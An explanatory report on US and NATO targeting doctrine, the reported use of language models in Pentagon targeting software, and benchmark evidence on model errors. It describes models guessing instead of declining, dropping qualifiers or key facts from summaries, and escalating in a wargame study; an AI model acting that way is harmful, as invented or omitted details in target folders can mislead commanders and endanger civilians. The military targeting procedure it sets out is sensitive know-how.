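# Language model errors in military targeting, and the checks that catch them

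## How does a military choose and approve a target?

Targeting is the process of selecting the things an armed force may act against, ranking them, and matching each with a weapon or some other means. In the US armed forces, it starts with a commander's written objectives and ends with a review of what a strike hit. Intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers, weapons specialists and aircrews all take part, and much of what they pass to one another is text. Armed forces now use large language models to write some of that text, so an error a model makes early on can reach people who never saw the source report.

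A large language model is a program that produces text, such as a summary or a ranked list, in answer to a request. It is first trained on very large amounts of text. Software has the model assign probabilities to what comes next in a passage, then adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable. Further training favours answers that people or other programs have rated highly. The model builds its answer one short piece at a time, often a word or part of a word, based on the request, any documents supplied with it, and the answer so far. This basic procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the documents, though developers can add such a comparison. Current models are often accurate, but a wrong sentence usually reads as smoothly as a right one.

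The fullest public account of the US procedure is *Joint Publication 3-60*, dated September 2018, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US armed services. Commanders must follow the publication unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. In a joint force, several services work under one joint force commander, and the air, land, maritime and special operations parts of the force are called "components".

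The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander is considering for attack or some other action. It can be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual, such as a computer account. Calling something a target does not mean that anyone has approved action against it. Under the doctrine, a potential target matters only to the extent that it enables an adversary activity that the commander needs to affect.

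### The six phases

The joint targeting cycle has six phases. They are listed below in logical order, but staffs may work on several at once and return to earlier ones.

**Phase 1, commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent.** The joint force commander and the planning staff turn direction from the President and the Secretary of Defense into objectives for the operation. They also write targeting guidance that specifies which kinds of target come first, how to identify them, what the force may do to them, and who besides the commander may validate targets or approve the final list. Planners and intelligence analysts propose measures for judging success later. The commander approves the objectives and the measures, and every later target nomination must refer to them.

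**Phase 2, target development and prioritisation.** Most of the intelligence writing happens in this phase. Analysts break a whole system, such as an air defence network, into radar sites, missile sites and airfields, then break an airfield into runways, fuel stores and maintenance areas. For each part, they estimate how much the system depends on it, how easily an attack would disrupt it and how quickly the adversary could restore it. This work produces nominations of particular entities.

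Once analysts have identified a potential target, they open an electronic target folder, a set of web pages and links in a central repository that holds the intelligence, location data and judgements about that target. Each folder has its own identification code. Analysts fill the folder in three stages (basic, intermediate and advanced). They add aimpoints, which for a bomb or missile are the measured coordinates it should hit, and record any restriction on how forces may act against the target.

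The target list an entity is on shows how far it has moved through the process. When its folder meets the intermediate standard, the entity goes on the candidate target list. After validation it moves to the joint target list, or to the restricted target list if some limit applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Components then nominate targets from these two lists for a set period, and staff, usually in the air component, merge the nominations into a draft of the joint integrated prioritized target list. Because the draft may hold more targets than the force can deal with in that period, staff draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. The line is only an estimate, and the force may still attack targets below it and leave some above it, but a high rank makes a strike more likely.

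A candidate target can go through two reviews before it joins the joint target list. One is vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind the target is accurate, with support from national intelligence agencies. Vetting is optional under the 2018 text. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander thinks analysts could easily have mischaracterised, or that may serve both civilian and military purposes, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. The commander does not have to accept the agencies' answers.

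During validation, a board or similar body reviews whether a target meets the commander's objectives and guidance, the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how units may use force). The 2018 text describes validation as a review of vetted targets, but it also makes vetting optional. On the most natural reading, a target that nobody marked as high-risk can reach the board without any outside agency having tested the intelligence.

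The no-strike list is a database of protected places that forces may not attack unless a place's status changes. It is separate from any target list and includes schools, hospitals, religious sites, and embassies of countries outside the conflict. Staff update it as new information arrives.

**Phase 3, capabilities analysis.** Weapons specialists in the components identify each target's vulnerabilities and pair them with weapons or non-lethal means. They discard infeasible pairings (a weapon may be suitable, but the target may be in a country where the force has no authority to use it) and list the rest with an estimate of each one's effects. Some inputs to those estimates, including the target's size, shape and hardness, come from the earlier description of the target, so a mistake in that description can carry over into the estimates.

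Collateral damage estimation (CDE) is part of this phase. Trained, certified staff normally carry out this stepwise US method to predict harm to civilians and civilian objects near an intended strike. The estimate informs the commander's decision but doesn't determine it, because the doctrine rules out a purely numerical test. If staff expect the collateral damage to exceed the criteria for the region, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

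**Phase 4, commander's decision and force assignment.** Component staff first condense each target folder, which may be long, into a target brief, and add the weapons calculations, the CDE result and an estimate of the chance that the weapon will reach the target. Summarising target folders is thus a prescribed step in US targeting, whether or not anyone uses a language model for it. Planners then assign aircraft, munitions and intelligence sensors to specific targets, and the joint force commander approves, rejects or modifies the draft prioritised list.

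At this point the commander normally receives a briefing on the plan and the reasons for it. The folders stay available, but the doctrine does not describe the commander reading them. Intelligence agencies should have another chance to raise concerns before the decision, especially if a long time has passed since validation. After approval, the components issue tasking orders, which tell units what to attack, when and with what.

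In **phase 5, mission planning and force execution**, the units that received the orders plan their missions in detail. They have direct access to the target information and the nominating staff's reasoning, so a pilot or mission planner can in principle question a target that looks wrong. During execution, staff have to check again whether the target still serves the objectives and whether its recorded location is accurate. Forces also need positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object they are about to attack is the intended, lawful target. The decision in this phase is whether to go ahead, switch to another target or cancel.

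In **phase 6, combat assessment**, analysts mainly produce the battle damage assessment, a staged review of what the strike hit and with what effect. They also report on collateral damage and how the munitions performed, then recommend whether to attack again. The next round of the cycle uses these findings, so an error in the assessment can carry over into a later target folder.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

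The steps above require time. Deliberate targeting handles targets planned in advance. Some of these are "scheduled", with a set time of attack, and others are "on-call", with a plan ready but no set time. Dynamic targeting handles targets found or changed too late for the plan, usually within the current 24-hour period. Such a target may already be on a list but not selected in this round, or it may be unexpected.

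The U.S. Air Force warns against confusing the difference between deliberate and dynamic targeting with the difference between fixed and mobile targets. Planners can deal with most mobile targets deliberately, while a bridge scheduled for destruction at a chosen hour may need attention at once because enemy troops have reached it early.

Dynamic targeting follows six steps, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess:

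- **Find.** Sensors or people detect something that might be a target. Staff decide whether it needs immediate action, can wait for deliberate targeting, needs more watching, or is no target at all, in which case they discard it or enter it on the no-strike list.
- **Fix.** Operators point sensors at it to establish what it is and exactly where it is. Positive identification comes from this step.
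- **Track.** Operators keep it under observation. If they lose it, they usually have to fix it again and may have to find it again.
- **Target.** Staff validate the target, check it against the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate collateral damage and choose a weapon. Someone with the authority to do so then approves the attack.
- **Engage.** The order goes to the unit, which attacks. Identification continues throughout, in case the situation changes.
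- **Assess.** Observers make a first estimate of the damage. They do not normally recommend a second attack on this basis alone, though a confirmed miss may justify one.

Planned targets also go through these steps, but mostly to confirm decisions that staff have already made. For an unexpected target, staff must use the fourth step to do most of the work of phases 2 to 4, which would otherwise take days or longer. Under the doctrine, the same general standards of intelligence apply. Staff may know less about the target before they attack it, but they must have sufficient intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. In the most compressed case, a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can complete the steps from find to engage with a much shorter approval process.

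A 2003 operation in Afghanistan, which the Joint Chiefs retell from an army journal, illustrates how planning and speed combine. A US-led task force in the Sami Ghar mountains gave priority to one target and tracked it through intercepted communications, human sources and imagery until a pattern emerged. Teams warned civilians by radio to avoid activities in the area. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. Imagery analysts assessed the likely collateral damage, the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target and received clearance, and the battle damage assessment recorded eight enemy dead. After the long preparation, only the last few checks had to happen that night. This looks like an on-call target, although the account does not use the term.

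### Where NATO differs

NATO has its own doctrine for allied operations, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), usually known as AJP-3.9. It is also organised around a joint targeting cycle that begins with the commander's intent, objectives and guidance. The 2021 edition removed all references to vetting because NATO considers vetting a national responsibility. NATO also adds an "exploit" step between "engage" and "assess".

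The United States recorded ten reservations to this edition, including one about the word "target". Under NATO's definition, people, groups, objects, buildings and areas can all be targets if forces can use lethal or non-lethal means on them to produce a specific physical or psychological effect, such as a change in attitudes or behaviour. The US definition is narrower because it requires that the thing perform a function for the threat, and the United States reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO operations. Under the US definition, whether a building is a target depends on what it is used for, so a folder that is wrong about the building's use is also wrong about whether it is a target.

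Germany made the opposite objection. It thought the new edition had limited targets to entities belonging to an adversary, and it preferred the older understanding, which included other actors. However, the British government's page for *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting (AJP-3.9)* describes the new edition using almost the same wording that Germany thought had been removed.

The United States has other reservations about target review and cases of doubt. NATO wants a gender adviser to review targets before validation, but the United States requires review only by intelligence, operations and legal staff. The United States also does not accept NATO's presumption that, when there is doubt, a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action.

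### What the public can read

The NATO text is public and five years old. The American one is eight years old and appears to be the newest edition of *Joint Publication 3-60* available to the public. A March 2025 doctrine chart still lists a publication on joint targeting (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2025), but the U.S. Air Force notes that opening it requires a common access card, the identity card of US defence personnel. The Air Force's own targeting doctrine is public and covers much of the same material.

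The detailed rules are in separate instructions from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, which have also been updated. The NATO text cites version C of the instruction on no-strike lists and CDE, from April 2018, and version C of the instruction on target development, from August 2018. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) cites versions E and D, respectively. The Pentagon restricts access to several of the later versions.

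That August 2026 syllabus is still good evidence that the structure has lasted. The school teaches the same six phases under the same names, the same sequence from find to assess, and vetting, validation and prioritisation as parts of managing the target lists. But the syllabus gives each lesson only a sentence or two, and it doesn't show whether vetting is still optional.

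## What are language models used for in targeting today?

US forces have language models in the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software they use to combine intelligence feeds, build target lists and plan strikes. They relied on Maven in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Pentagon officials have confirmed both points on the record but have said little about which targeting steps the language models carry out.

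The evidence comes in four grades. Official statements come from serving officials speaking publicly, sometimes under oath. Named testimony comes from identifiable people who have left government. Anonymous reports rely on a source the journalist or researcher doesn't identify. Vendor claims come from Palantir, which sells the software. Official statements aren't necessarily the most neutral, since the officials who run a programme also have to defend it.

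### Maven's image models and language models

The Maven Smart System, which officials often just call "Maven", is one product of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. This history comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

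Maven puts many sources of data on one map. US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data feeds to it by 2024, according to Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the project. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.

Maven's older AI models do image recognition. They search satellite pictures and drone video for objects such as vehicles, and Maven draws a yellow box around each one. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a boxed object and compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the attack and watches the result in the same program.

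Palantir added language models later, in a layer it calls the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Unpublished company documents that CSIS reviewed describe several tools in this layer. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents that they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people without programming skills build functions that run on a language model. Another feature includes a library, powered by a language model, of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. These are vendor claims about what the tools can do, and they don't show how often anyone uses the tools on a target.

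Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (the US agency for imagery and mapping), gave Manson a description closer to targeting. He said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image models. Batir is a named source, but he left government in 2025 and was describing what the models can do.

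Image models and language models fail in different ways. An image model returns a box and a label, often with a confidence score. It can miss a launcher or mistake a lorry for one, and it does worse on pictures unlike those it learned from. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a model trained on European scenes that has to find tanks in a desert. It also warns that image models can report a wrong label with high confidence. An analyst can still check the label against the picture inside the box. A language model returns sentences, which may cite a report that does not exist or leave out a "possibly" that was in the source. A reader has to go back to the sources to find these mistakes.

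Batir's example also suggests how one kind of error could turn into the other. A language model summarising thousands of detections could leave out the confidence score for an image model's doubtful label and state flatly that a launcher is present.

### The defence official's account

In March 2026 an unnamed US defence official described to *MIT Technology Review* how a chatbot could help prioritise targets. People would give a generative AI system a list of possible targets, ask it to analyse and rank them, and then check the result.

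This anonymous report describes a procedure and does not establish that US forces used it to rank any real strike list. The procedure fits the ranking step in the doctrine, and a model that ranks targets affects which ones fall above the cut line, even if it never proposes any.

The human check gives more protection when the reviewer reopens the target folders instead of reading only the model's ranked list and reasons, because the reviewer can then find out whether those reasons are true. Reopening the folders takes much longer, though, and uses up some of the time the model saved.

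The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, went further in an explainer the same month. It wrote that the Pentagon was "reportedly" using AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations in Iran, locate and prioritise the targets, and evaluate whether attacking them would be legal. This is a summary of press reports and refers to AI in general, so it is weak evidence about language models.

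### Iran and the daily totals

Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, said in a post on 11 March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. He added that advanced AI tools can reduce work that took hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. By "AI tools" he could mean image recognition, language models or both.

The best-known numbers come from Manson, who attributes them to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Before Maven, US forces could handle fewer than 100 targets a day. Image recognition raised that to 1,000, and language models raised it to 5,000. Accounts of her work differ on what the officials were counting. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, summarising an extract from her book in *WIRED*, writes of "hitting" targets. CSIS, which used the book, reports that an anonymous official described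 a fivefold increase in targeting speed.

The strikes on Iran make the first version hard to believe. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is about 340 a day, far below 5,000. Even in the first 24 hours, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets, still far fewer than 5,000, and planners had probably prepared many of them well before the war.

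So the 5,000 is best understood as targets "processed", meaning the number that staff using Maven could move through some part of the targeting process in a day. No public source specifies which part. It might include only detecting an object and pairing it with a weapon, or also validation and approval.

Five thousand targets a day is one every 17 seconds around the clock. If a person spent ten minutes checking each one, the work would take 833 hours a day, or about 70 people on twelve-hour shifts. A force could staff that, but not with the small targeting teams that Maven's supporters describe.

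James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, told the same conference as Stanley that Maven's user base had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000. He was counting everyone with access, and many of them may never work on a target or use its language tools.

### Whose models does Maven use?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude there, and Maven's language functions then ran on Claude. CSIS also cites press reports that US forces used Claude through Maven in the Iran war, and through an unspecified Palantir system in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela.

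The Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down in early 2026 because the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which requires defence contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using it. Anthropic sued. In August a judge in San Francisco found one of two such designations unlawful, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

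Meanwhile the Pentagon found other suppliers. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told senators on 19 May that the department had signed agreements with "virtually all" the leading model companies to work on classified networks (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). The companies include OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceX. One of the Pentagon's stated aims for these models, as quoted by Fudan University in Shanghai, is to "augment warfighter decision-making". That phrase is broad enough to cover targeting but doesn't mention it.

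Michael gave the clearest statement about Maven in September, when he told reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago", along with about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work overall. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports him saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models, and found Grok, from Musk's company xAI, much faster than either. He did not name Google's Gemini among the models they had tried.

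It is less clear which model US forces used during the main bombing campaign. In June, Stanley gave a sworn statement in a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data centres. Dawn's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* quotes Stanley as writing that Maven had "enabled" US forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Stanley also praised "the greatly increased operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model". Sunil (2026), in *Pentagon officials say Grok AI was used to fire 2,000 missiles*, takes this to mean that Grok launched the weapons, which the quoted words do not support.

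Stanley's statement is also hard to reconcile with CSIS's account, in which Claude had powered Maven's language functions up to that point. Grok might have supported other work, or Stanley might have meant a later four-day period. The Pentagon also had a reason to stress Grok's importance, because Stanley was explaining to a court why xAI's continued operation mattered to national security.

These changes limit what anyone can conclude from testing a single model. Error rates measured on Claude may not apply to ChatGPT or Grok, and Michael's public comparison was about speed and what users liked.

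Public information may also be getting scarcer. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered its Chief Digital and AI Office to take over Maven. That office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, and outside experts have urged it to publish the kind of information its predecessor did, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

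### How the software fits into staff work

Much of targeting is office work, so software of this kind suits it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call Maven a "decision support system", which takes in data, produces information suited to each user's job, and shares it so that everyone works from the same version. Such a system also automates some of the steps that follow a decision. For example, once a person approves an artillery strike, Maven can send the target details and the order straight to the Army's fire control software.

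Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's main example is the planning of air strikes, which runs on a 72-hour cycle. Target development and nomination take up about 24 of those hours. Staff have recently done most of the coordination in Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides, and different headquarters often hold different copies. They warn that if new information moves a place from the target list to the no-strike list, someone with an old copy may still plan to attack it.

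A proposed system would keep one current record for everyone, generate slides on demand and write much of the daily air tasking order, but it does not exist yet for air planning. For Army artillery, Maven reportedly already helps to identify targets, builds and shares target folders, and helps staff produce a prioritised list. Several three- and four-star headquarters also brief directly from Maven instead of making slides, so what a senior commander sees before a decision may come straight from the software.

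These tasks don't need a language model at every step. A database can keep lists in agreement, and a conventional scheduling program can assign aircraft. The paper proposes limiting language models to narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of documents that allies may see, because the risk of invented content is lower there. According to the paper, AI is unlikely to match weapons to targets reliably without experienced people.

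### Other armed forces

Much less is public about other countries. CSIS says that some NATO allies use Maven but does not list which language tools they have. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, Ukraine's Delta, and Chinese experiments with decision support at the strategic and tactical levels. They describe these as systems that use data, software and AI to gather and sort intelligence, usually for targeting. Older kinds of AI can do similar work, so this description does not show that any of them uses a language model to summarise or rank targets.

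### The military case for these tools

The volume of data is probably the strongest argument for using language models to find and condense relevant reports. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has said that before such software people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, these tools could leave analysts more time to judge the reports.

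Speed is one argument for using these systems, and the evidence for it comes partly from exercises. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. But this compares an exercise with a war, and it measures only output. Having fewer people also means fewer chances for someone to notice a mistake.

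Supporters also expect fewer human errors, such as those caused by copying data by hand between systems or using outdated spreadsheets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that the United States and its allies made grave targeting errors long before they had these tools, including the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and of a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. One shared, current record could plausibly prevent some errors of this kind. But that benefit would come mainly from better data management, and it doesn't show that a language model would summarize the record more accurately than an analyst. CSIS claims that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor" but gives no measured error rate.

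Another objection is that striking faster may not achieve much. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports his view nearly nine months into a war that the United States had not won. A count of targets struck also does not distinguish correct strikes from mistaken ones, and US military investigators believe that American forces were probably responsible for the strike on a girls' school in Minab.

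### Which tasks have public evidence?

| Task for a language model | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting operations in Iran, with no task specified | Stanley's sworn statement about Grok, quoted by Dawn | Official statement |
| Finding patterns in image detections | Batir's account to Manson, reported by CSIS | Named testimony |
| Suggesting courses of action | Batir's account and Palantir's demonstrations | Named testimony and vendor claim |
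| Ranking a list of targets | A defence official's account to *MIT Technology Review* | Anonymous report |
| Analysing documents that users upload | Palantir's description of Maven Threads | Vendor claim |
| Searching the rules on sharing intelligence | Palantir's description of its policy library | Vendor claim |

Staff have probably used Maven Threads to summarise target folders. Doctrine requires them to condense each folder into a target brief, Maven holds target folders, and Maven Threads works on documents. But none of the officials quoted above has said that a language model wrote a target brief, or that it summarised or ranked a particular target that US forces then struck.

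The evidence is thinner for the later stages. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco raise the possibility that language models could speed up battle damage assessment. The use of language models for vetting and collateral damage estimation is only a guess, based on how much of that work is reading and writing.

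## How often do language models get summaries and rankings wrong?

No one has published an error rate for language models doing targeting work. Public tests from 2025 and 2026 use other material, and the models' failure rates in them range from under 1% to about two-thirds, largely because the tests count different things.

Answering questions from memory, summarising supplied documents and ranking a list are separate abilities. A model that answers from memory relies on what training left in its internal numbers. Condensing a target folder requires summarising, and the procedure that a defence official described to *MIT Technology Review* requires ranking. Answering from memory is the easiest to test, because each question has a known answer, and it produces the most alarming results.

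### Answering from memory

AA-Omniscience tests language models' memory by asking them questions without giving them documents to consult. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing company, launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models can answer or decline, and graders mark each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

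The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, on half of the questions it didn't get right. It doesn't mean that half of all its answers were false. Accuracy, a separate score, is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so declining doesn't lower it.

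The table shows results for four recent models. The results for the first three come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the fourth model came out in November. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
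| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than either Gemini model and has the best net score on the test. But when it lacks the answer, it guesses more than half the time. Which model is safer depends on whether the user can tell a guess from a fact, which an analyst with no other source usually can't do.

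OpenAI's models matter more for Maven, since the Pentagon says that Maven's users have moved to newer versions of ChatGPT and to Grok. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Those figures aren't strictly comparable with later ones, because an October revision of the test removed questions that had become too easy. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% in October. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored better overall, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. A force that replaces one model with another therefore can't assume that the new one guesses less.

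The rate also varies with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. The effort setting controls how much text the model generates to work through a problem before it answers. Public statements about Maven do not give the model versions or effort settings.

There is some reason to trust these numbers. Across 86 models, net scores on the questions that Artificial Analysis has made public differed from those on its private questions by only 0.2 points on average, which suggests that developers have not inflated the scores much by training their models on the public questions.

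Developers also publish their own test results, which can change after a model's release. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had raised some of Astra's published scores and kept changing others after the launch. A procurement officer who sees a "hallucination rate" in a brochure needs to ask how the developer calculated it and whether it is still current.

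### Summarising supplied documents

When a model summarises documents, the request already contains the facts, but the model can make more kinds of error. It can add something the documents don't contain, leave out something important, drop a qualifier such as "possibly", or treat an old report as current.

Tests of whether a summary is faithful to its source mainly look for added claims. For its long-running Hallucination Leaderboard, the software company Vectara has models summarise documents and counts the summaries that contain unsupported content. *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*, from The Day After AI, reports that in October 2025 Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7%, second only to a specialised model from AntGroup at 0.6%. The source is a small blog and both models are now old, but the figures show how well a model can do on this narrow measure. The leaderboard's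 count doesn't include omissions, such as a summary leaving out a sentence that should have stopped a strike.

A harder test is GDP.pdf, which the data company Surge AI created and Artificial Analysis runs. It uses 100 professional documents from ten fields, 4,592 pages in all. The model has to combine evidence from text, tables, charts, footnotes and exclusions in a single response. Experts wrote 1,275 grading criteria, and a response passes a task only if it meets all the criteria for that task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the best model in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of tasks. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave a score of 33.4% for Gemini 4 Neon at high effort, in line with the best scores so far.

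A model with a pass rate of one-third can still meet most of the criteria. Suppose each document has one task with about 13 criteria, and the model meets each criterion with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all of them is then *p* to the power of 13, so a pass rate of 33% implies a *p* of about 92%. Real failures probably cluster in the hard documents, which would make the true average somewhat lower. So the model gets most things right in most documents, but in two out of three it gets at least one expert-specified point wrong or leaves it out.

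A score of 92% might be good enough for an ordinary business report, but in a target folder, a single missed point, such as a note that a building changed hands, can decide whether the target is lawful. The all-or-nothing score is therefore probably more relevant here, although missing some of the criteria in GDP.pdf would be more serious than missing others.

More computation doesn't reliably help. Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at high effort but 28.0% at the next setting up. With about a hundred tasks, the five-point gap could partly be chance, but it gives little reason to assume that the highest setting is the most accurate.

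Omission can also get worse from one version of a model to the next. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's overall index but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software code. Artificial Analysis attributed the drop to the new model leaving key facts out of its responses more often. This may not carry over to intelligence reporting, which is very different from code. But an upgrade can raise a model's overall score and still make it more likely to leave out key facts that a summary should include.

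Grading a response against a checklist of required points catches omissions, but it can miss invented statements. Artificial Analysis ran into this problem with legal work. Its current version of a benchmark from the legal software company Harvey has 120 private tasks, and graders compare each document the model produces with the source files. A response that meets every criterion but contains a material invention gets no credit.

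None of these tests separately scores how often a model drops a source's uncertainty, or how it handles disagreements between old and new documents. RAND, a US research institute, built a benchmark on technical policy reports, which are probably closer to intelligence writing than most test material. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues suggest trying newer reasoning models on the tasks that depend more on context. They leave claims that span several documents to future work, which they say could include finding conflicts between sources and tracking recommendations over time. A target folder often grows over months, so comparing sources and dates is a large part of reading one.

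### Why a memory score doesn't predict a summary score

Two models have results on both kinds of test. On AA-Omniscience in October, Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and GPT-6 Astra had 50%. On GDP.pdf, Carbon passed 28.4% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2%, a difference small enough that it might not be real. Carbon did 39 points better on AA-Omniscience but at best tied with GPT-6 Astra on GDP.pdf.

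The tests reward different behaviour. A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining whenever it is unsure. Declining doesn't help with a 46-page document, where the model has to find the relevant passages and decide what to keep. Even a model that rarely guesses can skip a footnote, and one that guesses freely without documents may still copy carefully from those it is given.

The memory score still has some bearing on targeting. Suppose a target brief has a line for a confirming source, but the folder contains none. The model can leave the line blank or fill it with something plausible, which is roughly the choice that AA-Omniscience tests. A model that guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer correctly seems a worse choice for that line than one that guesses on 4%, but it is unknown how much worse it would be with a real folder.

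A user can find errors in a summary by checking it against the folder, but needs outside evidence to check an answer the model gave from memory.

### Ranking a list

Ranking is harder to score because there's usually no correct order to compare with. Two experienced officers could rank the same 50 targets differently and both have good reasons. But a tester can still measure consistency. The ranking should stay the same if the tester shuffles the list, pastes in a second copy of a report, or rewords the request without changing its meaning.

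A language model's answer can change with the order, repetition or wording of its input, because the model computes the answer from all of that text. On a prioritised target list, small shifts matter most near the cut line. A useful measure would be the share of targets that cross the line when only the order of the input changes. No one seems to have published this figure for target lists.

A consistent ranking can still be wrong. If a model always ranks first the target with the most paragraphs written about it, shuffling the list won't reveal the problem.

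The closest evidence on wording comes from wargames in which models choose actions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, play eight countries through a 14-day crisis. Each day, the countries chose from 27 actions, each with an escalation score from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran the experiment ten times under each condition.

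First they varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The average escalation score per country fell from 6.37 at a temperature of 1.0 to 3.96 at 0.5 and 3.33 at 0.01. Scores also varied less between runs with the same instructions, ranging from about 1 to 12 at 1.0 and from about 1 to 5 at 0.01.

Then they changed the instructions. The original prompt had about 1,800 words, and each change added fewer than 50:

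| Addition to the prompt | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| A summary of research on escalation | not much lower | −8% |
| A request to weigh objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| A request to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

Elbaum and Panter argue that if a sentence or two can cut escalation by more than half, users without technical training can control the model's behaviour, and calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their reading is fair for users who know which behaviour they want and write their prompts carefully. But if adding less than 3% to a prompt changes the outcome that much, two analysts in a busy targeting cell who phrase the same request differently may get different answers without noticing. The de-escalation prompt changed the meaning of the request, though, so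 the experiment doesn't show how a model responds to a paraphrase. Elbaum and Panter also deliberately chose a weak model with little safety training, and larger current models may be steadier.

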